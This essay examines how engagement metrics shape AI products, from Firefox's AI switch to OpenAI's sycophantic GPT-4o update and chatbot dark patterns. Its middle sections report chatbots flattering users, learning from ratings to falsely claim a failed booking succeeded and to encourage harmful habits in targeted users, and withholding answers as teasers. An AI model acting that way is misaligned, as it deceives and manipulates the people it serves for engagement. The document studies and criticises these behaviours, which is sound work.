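Here *w* is the share of users who want AI gone, *k* is the share of them who know about the switch, and *b* is the share of those who know about it that bother to use it. If 1 percent of users want AI gone and all of them know about the switch and use it, the result is 1 percent. The result is also 1 percent if 10 percent want AI gone, a fifth of them know about the switch, and half of those use it.

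The count may be too low. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that it covers both phones and computers, but the switch was announced first for computers, so some phone users in the total may have had less time to use it. Firefox also lets people turn off the usage reports that such figures presumably depend on, and people who do so are probably more likely than most to block AI. Others may have left for another browser, as some threatened to.

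Enzor-DeMeo's account suggests that people who found the controls used them thoughtfully. He says that most people found translation valuable, and that users were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI. He describes translation as machine learning, but Mozilla's help page says that Firefox translates pages with generative AI. Because Mozilla's own descriptions differ, users can hardly be expected to know what a switch labeled "AI" will remove.

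### How much defaults matter

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If people were otherwise evenly split between two options, an effect of that size would lead about 63 percent of them to choose the preselected one.

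An average default effect therefore could not explain why only 1 percent of users turned AI off if hostility to it were widespread. If half of Firefox's users wanted AI gone, more than a third should have turned it off. But the average is a poor guide to any particular case. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports that 98 percent of the variation between the results in this meta-analysis reflected real differences between studies instead of chance, and that many studies found no effect or the opposite one. Defaults also had less influence when people had more time to decide. Firefox users have unlimited time, but they may not know there is a choice to make, whereas people who leave a box unticked on a form have at least seen it.

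Evidence from software is closer to the Firefox case. *Influencing Software Usage* (1998) cites a report by Netscape, whose browser Firefox descends from, that 40 percent of visitors to its website came because they had never changed their browser's home page. In *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), most participants had kept the default settings for the records online services hold about them.

The closest comparison is *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of websites that refuse to let AI companies train on their content. Defaults set by web service providers accounted for 15 to 78 percent of the refusals. Where website owners had to make the choice themselves, few did, even though they had a more obvious stake in it than someone with an unwanted tab suggestion. Their inaction is weak evidence of whether they would have agreed to training if asked.

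Firefox's users may be less passive than most. Windows PCs, Macs and most phones come with a different browser, so most Firefox users, or someone helping them, must have changed at least one default already. That makes it a little more likely that those who left the switch alone are content with the AI features than if the same figure came from Edge or Chrome. Even so, the 1 percent is best treated as a minimum for the share of users who wanted AI gone, since it includes nearly no one who didn't and leaves out an unknown number who did but never used the switch.

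### An experiment that would settle it

Mozilla could find out by randomly dividing new users into three groups. The first would get Firefox as it is now. The second would see a notice at first launch saying where to find the AI controls. The third would have to answer "Do you want AI features in Firefox?", with neither answer preselected.

The notice would raise *k*, the share who know about the switch, to nearly 100 percent. The question would do the same and also raise *b*, because answering takes one click. The table uses the formula above with invented numbers to show what each explanation predicts.

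| If the truth is that… | Firefox as it is | With a notice | With a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% want AI gone, and all know and act | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% want it gone, but only a tenth of them know about the switch | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% want it gone and know about the switch, but only a tenth of them bother | 1% | 1% | 10% |

Real results would be messier, because some people with no opinion would say no just to get past the question, and others would say no to "AI" without realizing that this also turned off translation. Mozilla could reduce the second problem by asking about each feature separately. *Users' Activity Logs* cites research in which people understood their choices less well when an interface had preset answers, and preferred having to choose each setting themselves. Mozilla could also check a month later how many people had changed their answer.

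The experiment would need only a few tens of thousands of people, a tiny part of Firefox's audience. Asking everyone is harder to justify. If 200 million users each spent five seconds on the question, the total would be about 278,000 hours, and many of them would have been happy either way.

Mozilla could also run a simpler test by counting how many people have opened the AI controls page. If 5 percent of users have opened it and most of them blocked something, the main obstacle is getting to the page. If half of all users have opened it and only 4 percent of all users blocked anything, most people are probably content. Enzor-DeMeo gives only the number who used the controls, which is a usage metric as hard to interpret as a count of clicks on an AI button.

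### Using AI without trusting it

Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding from the 1 percent that people love AI, and cites a Pew Research Center survey. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) questioned 5,119 American adults in February, during the week before Mozilla released the switch.

| What American adults told Pew | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots | 49% |
| Use them daily | 24% |
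| Read AI summaries above search results | 60% |
| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| Expect AI to make their personal information less secure | 71% |
| Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% |

Chatbot use had risen from 33 percent in 2024, though Pew worded the question slightly differently that year. The share without confidence in companies had not changed. Since 49 and 59 add up to 108, at least 8 percent of adults must both use chatbots and lack confidence in the companies, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society.

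People can have good reasons for this combination. Thirty percent of adults said chatbots help their productivity, and only 5 percent said they hurt it. Someone can be suspicious of AI companies and still want a Spanish web page translated into English. The survey therefore doesn't show that 59 percent of Firefox users want AI gone, especially since Pew surveyed only Americans and Firefox has users worldwide. But it makes enthusiasm an unlikely explanation for the 96 percent who changed nothing.

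The figure for search summaries warrants the same caution as Mozilla's. Google puts its summaries at the top of the page and offers no way to turn them off, so people read them partly because they see them first.

### How many steps a refusal takes

Other companies' off switches are generally harder to use than Firefox's. Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life*, an October 2026 guide from the British consumer organization Which?, gives instructions for Microsoft's products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Schulz's *How to wipe AI from your life* (2026) both cover phones. The table counts each menu, button, switch and confirmation as one step, starting from an open program or the phone's home screen.

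| What the user wants gone | Steps | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| All of Firefox's AI features | 4 | AI in websites, search engines and some extensions |
| Gemini app, on some Android phones | 2 | Google Assistant |
| Copilot app in Windows 11 | 6 | Copilot in Microsoft 365 |
| Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | 15, plus three restarts | Copilot in Outlook and on other devices |
| Apple Intelligence on an iPhone | At least 5 | Whatever the user has not restricted |
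| Galaxy AI on a Samsung phone | 2, plus 1 for each service | Bixby, Samsung's assistant, which has its own settings |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | No off switch | AI Overviews |

The Microsoft 365 total is high because people have to repeat five steps in each program on each computer. The iPhone controls are under Screen Time, which is an odd place for them. Schulz describes an iPhone owner whose phone updated itself overnight and began summarizing her messages. Firefox's block on future features is meant to prevent that kind of surprise. For Google, Schulz suggests adding "-AI" to searches, which removes most of the summaries but has to be done each time.

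Some people want to turn off only part of an AI tool. EFF explains that an iPhone user who wants to keep Siri but stop it from sending WhatsApp messages has to go through four steps for that one app. Getting rid of a tool is also a separate choice from keeping one's data out of AI training. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) argues that people should always be able to refuse training, even if they like the tool.

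Whether people can find a setting matters more than how many steps it takes. Which? says its members ask its advisers how to remove Copilot in Office far more often than any other AI feature. Turning it off in Word takes only five steps, so these requests suggest that many people can't find the setting or don't know about it. This also suggests that some of Firefox's 96 percent may never have heard of its switch.

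Mozilla's *Old habits die hard* accuses Microsoft of deceptive design, partly for automatically installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on computers that had the Office programs. Mozilla competes with Microsoft and so has an interest in saying this, but its own switch for turning AI off meets the standard for a light pattern. The switch is clearly described and takes seconds to use, and people who refuse AI lose nothing else.

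Microsoft may be moving in the same direction. When Mozilla promised its switch, Windows Central noted that neither Edge nor Chrome had a clear one-click way to disable AI throughout the browser. In October 2026, Microsoft was testing a switch for "on-device" AI features in Canary, an early test version of Edge. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, says it was unclear exactly what the switch turned off. If it covers only AI that runs on the user's own computer, it won't affect any that runs on Microsoft's servers, and many people who use the switch will think they have turned off more AI than they have.

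## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A usage metric can affect what an AI product says as well as where its buttons go. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree with users at the cost of accuracy or good advice. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and both the company and The New York Times later explained how the update had passed OpenAI's tests.

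### How the update got through

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

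Engineers built many versions of the April update, each trained slightly differently. They chose the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. A version later known inside the company as HH was the clear winner. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

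The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers found the model slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI admits that its release process had no test for sycophancy, and that trusting the user data over the testers' impressions was "the wrong call".

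Users complained immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the "last couple of" updates made ChatGPT annoying in this way, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back any further because doing so would have lost GG's improvements in math, science and coding.

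### How a thumbs-up enters training

OpenAI used approval from users to train HH, and then again to choose among the finished versions. A company could do either without the other.

OpenAI describes the training roughly like this:

1. Engineers start with a model that has learned from a huge amount of text, and train it further on examples of ideal answers.
2. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
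3. A set of reward signals rates each answer. They cover whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like that kind of answer.
4. The training process adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users don't rate the practice answers in step 2, so a signal like this usually comes from a second model trained to predict what people would approve of. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

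This can happen suddenly. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering one.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 8 | 5 |
| Predicted user approval | 4 | 9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one only when user approval counts for more than 37.5 percent of the total. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to that weight would look harmless separately but together would reverse the result. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself.

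Besides collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and recorded which they preferred. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers therefore kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

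### Choosing a winner by retention

A company can also end up with a flattering chatbot without training on approval at all. The following model is an illustration and does not describe OpenAI's actual tests. Suppose a company builds ten versions of a chatbot and releases whichever brings back the most users. The versions vary in helpfulness and in flattery, independently and by the same amount, and users respond equally to both:

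**retention = helpfulness + flattery**

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten versions is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The sum of two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one, so the winner's total is 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18, single-score standard deviations above average. Helpfulness and flattery each contribute half of that, so the winner is about 1.09 standard deviations more helpful and 1.09 more flattering than the average version, even though nobody at the company wanted flattery.

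| How the company picks one of ten versions | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| By helpfulness alone | 1.54 | 0 |
| By retention | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| By retention, when the versions differ half as much in helpfulness | 0.34 | 1.38 |

The last row is probably closest to what OpenAI did. The company had already discarded the versions with lower scores on intelligence and safety, so the ones that reached the A/B test were probably similar in ability. They could still differ a lot in manner, because OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy. Careful screening for ability can therefore make an A/B test more sensitive to flattery. With only five versions, the gains in the second row would be 0.82 each.

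This supports a more general argument that A/B testing selects for chatbots that retain users, whatever their makers intend. A company that keeps only the changes that bring people back will keep better answers, but also anything else that has that effect, such as agreeing with users, never admitting ignorance, or ending an answer with a teaser so that the user asks for the rest.

People who make this argument concede that each test contributes very little selection. Choosing between two versions provides at most one bit of information, and choosing among ten provides about 3.3. Training can use millions of ratings, each with information about a particular answer, so it is the more likely cause if a chatbot becomes much more flattering in one update.

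The number of bits doesn't determine how much a choice matters, though. A single yes-or-no decision has a large effect if one of the two versions is badly flawed. The effects can also add up. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If it had picked each from ten versions that varied around the previous winner as in the illustration, flattery would have risen by about 5.4 standard deviations. This is an upper estimate because a company may notice the drift and correct it.

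The evidence suggests that HH's problems came mainly from training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the withdrawal, OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. The A/B test then failed as a safeguard because it also favored what users liked.

### Experiments on approval and flattery

Researchers had shown before HH that training on user approval could teach a model to deceive users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking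 had succeeded.

In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use, and some approved when it encouraged those habits. Even when only 2 percent of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its average behavior across all users would hardly have changed.

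The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard sycophancy tests often did not show that the trained models had become worse.

Another language model simulated the users, and the researchers gave it preferences that rewarded bad behavior. The experiments show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens with real people. The models were also far weaker than current ones. Still, HH was trained on real users' ratings and failed in a broadly similar way a few months later.

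Experiments have since made it clearer why approval is a poor guide. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to treat their actions as justified, and for the other half, as unjustified.

| Compared with the critical chatbot, people who had the flattering one… | Difference |
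|---|---|
| Rated themselves as more in the right | +25% |
| Were less willing to apologize or make amends | −10% |
| Rated the answers as better | +9% |
| Said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions | +13% |

If a company had A/B tested these two chatbots, it would have released the flattering one. People in both groups were about equally likely to describe their chatbot as objective, so people evidently had trouble noticing the flattery.

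The comparison is somewhat unfair to users because the other chatbot was instructed to find fault. Most people would rather return to an adviser who takes their side than to one who condemns them, and a balanced chatbot might have done better than either. A companion experiment with 804 people partly avoided this problem. Participants read a Reddit user's account of a conflict and imagined being that person. Other Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so the critical answer agreed with their verdict. The flattering answer again got ratings 9 percent higher. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

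The companion experiment also varied the chatbot's style. A warm, casual tone did not affect how people judged the conflict, which suggests that a chatbot can be friendly without misleading its users.

### Does coming back show that ChatGPT is useful?

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, is OpenAI's fullest reply to the charge that it wants to keep people hooked. OpenAI says it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people have done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it says this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

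Retention is a better metric than session length for a product like ChatGPT. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a lab result in two minutes is likely to come back with the next one, and session length would not reflect that benefit. But HH is a counterexample to the claim that a product is useful if users return to it, because HH increased daily returns and OpenAI itself decided that it was bad for users.

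OpenAI could answer that the A/B test was too short. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed a focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with people who enjoy praise for a week and then tire of it, as many who complained about the update did.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Platformer reported that the sudden loss of the old model set off a huge backlash. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them protested against losing the model, which they described as a companion that understood them. They were ideal customers by any retention metric, but GPT-4o may have helped some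 of them and harmed others, and their loyalty doesn't show which.

OpenAI's interest in daily users also increased. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In December, Altman declared a "code red" that paused side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks so that staff could improve ChatGPT, as Schechner and colleagues report. By early 2026, he was telling employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month (The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*).

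This doesn't mean that OpenAI went back to flattery, since a company can gain 5 percent more daily users with faster answers or a better app. But the goal weakens OpenAI's argument because of Goodhart's law. Once teams have to meet a target for daily users by December, the company needs another way to check that people are better off. For example, it could ask a random sample of users, a month after ChatGPT gave them advice, whether the advice had turned out well, and compare the answers between versions.

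### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. Treating these problems as a reason to block a launch is the most important change, because it gives the people who noticed the problem a way to stop a release. OpenAI also promised to invite volunteers to try some models early and to announce even subtle updates.

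In August 2025, ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. The first version of the message asked whether it was a good time for a break and had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The reminder is a light pattern because it is open and easy to dismiss, but neither button is clearly labeled as a way to stop.

Later that year, OpenAI let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". This is a better way to satisfy people who miss a warmer chatbot than making the default warmer for everyone, as long as the friendly version is as honest about facts as the others.

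### Was it a dark pattern?

HH meets both of Caragay and colleagues' conditions. People who ask for advice expect an honest opinion, but HH flattered them, which brought them back more often and benefited OpenAI. The flattery was also hard to refuse. Users could write instructions asking for blunter answers, but those who believed the praise had no reason to.

Even so, HH looks more like an antipattern than a dark pattern in Brignull's original sense. OpenAI seems to have mistaken approval for quality, and it reversed the decision after a weekend. GG is harder to excuse. OpenAI knew by the end of April that GG was too flattering, but made it the default again without clearly warning users. The decision was defensible because GG's improvements in math and coding benefited users, but people asking about their marriages or their health got the flattery and didn't need those improvements.

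The harm could be serious for some of them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of these people would have been ill anyway, and neither figure isolates the effect of sycophancy, let alone of HH, which was available for only a few days.

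In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general investigating OpenAI demanded its records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October, eight states sued, alleging that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging and then abused the trust this created, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young people and keeps adding safeguards.

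The allegation goes beyond the public evidence about HH, which shows that OpenAI accepted a flattering model because users liked it. Internal records could show whether anyone at the company knew how much of the increase in returning users came from flattery.

### What the companies say about engagement

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released HH. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Fortune noted. The rule had little effect on the release because OpenAI had no test that measured whether HH followed it.

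Anthropic, a competitor that makes the chatbot Claude, has published a similar document. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but probably not if they have said they want to improve their programming. Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives.

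This is close to the standard for a light pattern, and more demanding than OpenAI's statement of August 2025. OpenAI treats a return visit as a sign of usefulness, whereas under the constitution, it also matters why the person came back. However, OpenAI's statement covers what the company measures, while the constitution describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but it does not set which metrics the company's product teams may use to choose between versions. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success and that training may not always produce the behavior they describe.

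Anthropic therefore has some of the same incentives as OpenAI, and its stated policy needs testing too. It has had a test for sycophancy since 2022, three years before HH. More recently, it measured sycophancy in 37,657 real conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. Measurements like these are more useful than a retention figure, as long as a bad result can stop a release that users like.

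## Chatbot answers that end with an offer to continue

A chatbot can also bring people back with the last sentence of an answer. ChatGPT has long ended many of its answers with an offer to do more, such as shortening a draft or turning a list into a table. The offer often begins "Would you like me to". People who accept may get something useful. They also send one more message, and a company that counts messages records the same gain whether or not the message was worth sending.

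### From offers to teasers

OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT carries a conversation forward several times, and has usually described the change as an improvement. The update of 25 April 2025, which made GPT-4o flatter users, was meant to make the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's testers thought the updated model did too much to keep conversations going. On 3 March 2026, the company introduced GPT-5.3 Instant and promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends".

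In early 2026, some of ChatGPT's offers became teasers, which hint at information but withhold it so that the user asks for more. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the American nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gives the example "If you want, I'll tell you what it is".

On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing". OpenAI's examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The second is typical clickbait, but the first could just as well begin an ordinary offer.

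OpenAI has not publicly explained where the teasers came from. Training on users' ratings may have rewarded them, or they may have helped one version of the model win an A/B test on retention. The model could also have picked up the style from clickbait on the web. Or OpenAI may have overcorrected when it tried to remove dead ends, but that explanation fits only if the teasers began with the March model, and OpenAI gives no starting date.

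OpenAI's update treated the phrasing as a fault, which is some evidence that it wasn't a deliberate policy, although companies also drop deliberate tactics when people complain.

### Current models

OpenAI said only that it had reduced teasers. In May 2026, Joshi and colleagues still wrote that ChatGPT and Claude frequently end answers with follow-up questions, suggested next steps or teasers. They gave no count and did not mention Gemini in that passage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released new models since then, and there is little documentation of how often these models end answers with an offer to continue.

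ChatGPT's settings let people choose a style and adjust traits such as warmth and the use of emoji. By the end of May, OpenAI had not announced a separate setting to turn off offers at the end of answers. People can partly get around this by giving ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini a standing instruction to stop once the question is answered. This takes a minute, but the model may not always follow the instruction, and it only helps people who think to give one. An instruction never to ask questions could also make answers worse, because a chatbot sometimes needs to ask one.

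### A next step, a question and a teaser

In this invented example, someone asks a chatbot for a packing list for a three-day hike.

| Ending | What the chatbot writes | If the user doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| Useful next step | A complete list, then an offer to sort it by weight | They have a complete list |
| Clarifying question | A short list, then a question about whether they will sleep in huts or tents | They have a list that may not suit their trip |
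| Withheld information | A list, then a hint that most hikers forget one item that can ruin the trip, and an offer to name it | They lack an item that belonged on the list |

The clarifying question is justified because only the user knows the answer. The teaser is not, because the chatbot could name the forgotten item itself. If the item is blister plasters, naming it takes two words, far fewer than the hint. The hint may also be false. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so it may mention a surprising item before it has selected one, and then have to produce something that fits.

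Suppose 100 people get the packing list and 60 of them want to know the missing item. Reading its name takes 1 second, reading the hint takes 2, and asking for the item and getting the answer takes 10.

| | Item on the list | Item held back |
|---|---|---|
| People who learn what it is | 100 | 60 |
| Total time spent | 100 seconds | 800 seconds |
| Additional messages | 0 | 60 |

Users lose time and information, while the company gains 60 messages. By contrast, if the offer to sort the list by weight also takes 2 seconds to read and saves a minute for each user who accepts, it is worth making as long as more than about 3 percent of users accept.

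Most closing offers are therefore light patterns. People can see what they are and ignore them with almost no effort, although an offer after every answer can become a nuisance. A teaser that withholds part of the answer meets both of Caragay and colleagues' conditions for a dark pattern, because people expect the whole answer and the company gains from giving them less. Under Brignull's original definition, it would also matter whether anyone at OpenAI intended this, which is unknown.

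### What advertising changes

ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes the ads as support for a free version and reports that by the end of August they were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. These rates are projected from a short period to a full year, so the latest may reflect a seasonal peak.

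More than 100,000 advertisers have used ChatGPT Ads. It covers 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, or 83 according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

Before OpenAI introduced the ads, another message from someone on the free version used computing power and earned nothing directly, though it could bring in revenue later if that person subscribed. Now it can also bring in revenue immediately by creating another opportunity to show an ad.

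Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, $3 billion a year is only $2.50 per person, or about 5 cents a week. But suppose people send an average of 20 messages a week (an invented number) and every message earns the same. If better teasers got each person to send one more message a week, OpenAI would take in another $150 million a year. The real gain would be smaller, because answers cost money to produce and someone who has just typed "yes, tell me" may not be shopping for anything.

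Longer conversations also reveal more about what people want to buy. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model works out people's intent from several turns of a conversation before an auction decides which ad appears. If someone asks about hiking boots, a question about their budget helps ChatGPT recommend a pair and could also help the system choose an ad, but the user can't tell which purpose the question served.

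None of this shows that ad revenue has influenced how ChatGPT ends its answers. OpenAI reduced the teasers about a month after the ads began, which is the opposite of what a company seeking more messages would do. But OpenAI's fullest statement that it cares little about time spent in ChatGPT dates from August 2025, before ads gave it a stronger incentive to keep users in conversation.

### When fewer questions are worse

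Fewer follow-up questions are not always better. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which people told chatbots about distress, personal struggles or beliefs about themselves. In one part of the data, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. Another model labeled each message and answer by type, and the researchers estimated how likely GPT-4.1 was to give each type of answer.

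When people expressed inner distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. For distress caused by outside events, it fell by 6.5 points a week. After messages about inner distress, GPT-4.1 increasingly set limits on what it would discuss or referred people elsewhere, and it rarely challenged what they said.

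Chu and colleagues treat the decline in follow-up questions as a failing. They argue that these questions help people work through a problem, and that without them people may brood on it or have their beliefs confirmed. This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether anyone was worse off. A referral to a doctor or a friend may be better than another question. GPT-4.1 also had access to earlier sessions, so fewer questions may have been necessary by the fourth week.

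The study also included conversations with Replika, a companion app, which consistently asked distressed users follow-up questions. Replika did well by this standard, although a company that wanted to keep lonely people talking might design the same behavior. Counting questions cannot distinguish that motive from a wish to help, but looking at their content would help. "How long have you felt like this?" is about the person's problem, while an offer to write a poem about their sadness mostly prolongs the chat.

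### CDT's 37 patterns

The CDT report is the broadest catalogue of dark patterns in chatbots. It covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika, and sorts 37 patterns into five groups.

| Group | One of the examples |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Meta AI promises to keep a secret, although company staff may be able to read chats |
| Informationally misleading design | A chatbot poses as a therapist |
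| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Replika rewards people for logging in every day |
| False social and emotional connection | A companion pleads with the user to stay |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Replika sends blurred "romantic selfies" that the user cannot open without paying |

Joshi and colleagues drew the patterns from earlier research on websites, games, robots and other technology. They kept those that could apply to chatbots, worked out what each would look like in a conversation, and illustrated many of them with news reports and their own test chats. They warn that the same prompt may produce a different answer next time.

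The list therefore shows what chatbots could do, and in many cases have done at least once, but not how often they do it. A few entries are hypothetical. For example, the researchers had not yet seen a chatbot demand payment to let users keep something they already had, such as saved memories.

The researchers give closing offers several names. They call teasers "infinite scrolling", after feeds that never end. The comparison is loose, as they partly acknowledge, because a feed keeps loading while a chatbot waits for a reply. ChatGPT and Claude answered a question about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions, which the researchers call "privacy Zuckering", a term for getting people to share more than they meant to. ChatGPT also explained lab results and offered to interpret the user's own report, which the researchers call "safety blackmail".

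Those last two labels are too harsh. Nobody can plan a room without knowing its size, and people who ask about lab results usually have some they want to understand. ChatGPT also suggested leaving out the name and ID number. The researchers are right that answering such requests gives the company sensitive data. But they also concede that follow-up questions can be helpful, which leaves the reader to decide which ones are dark patterns.

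They recommend natural breaks in conversations, easy ways to leave, and summaries that show people how much they use the chatbot.

### Attempts to measure it

DarkBench, which Esben Kran and others published in 2025, was an early attempt to measure dark patterns in chatbots. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts each and used other language models to judge the answers. The prompts tested for six behaviors, including flattery and favoring the developer's own products. On average, the judges found the behavior being tested in 48 percent of answers.

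One of DarkBench's six categories was called "user retention", and Meta's Llama 3 70B showed it in 97 percent of its answers. This category covered chatbots presenting themselves as the user's friend, so the figure is weak evidence about closing offers. The prompts were also written to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, add that DarkBench uses a model to judge the answers and does not measure whether people notice the patterns. The models it tested are also now old.

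*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic prompts and covers models released as recently as September 2026. Its benchmark is based on WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The benchmark contains 969 opening messages, of which 322 are real and 647 are AI rewrites of real ones.

The researchers check for nine kinds of behavior. One is "engagement hooks", any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. They gave each message to three older models and kept a check for each behavior that at least one of them showed, for a total of 3,147 checks. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the newer models' answers. The table shows how often some of these newer models failed. The figures for Gemini and GPT-4o are calculated from separate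 results for the real and rewritten messages.

| Model | Checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
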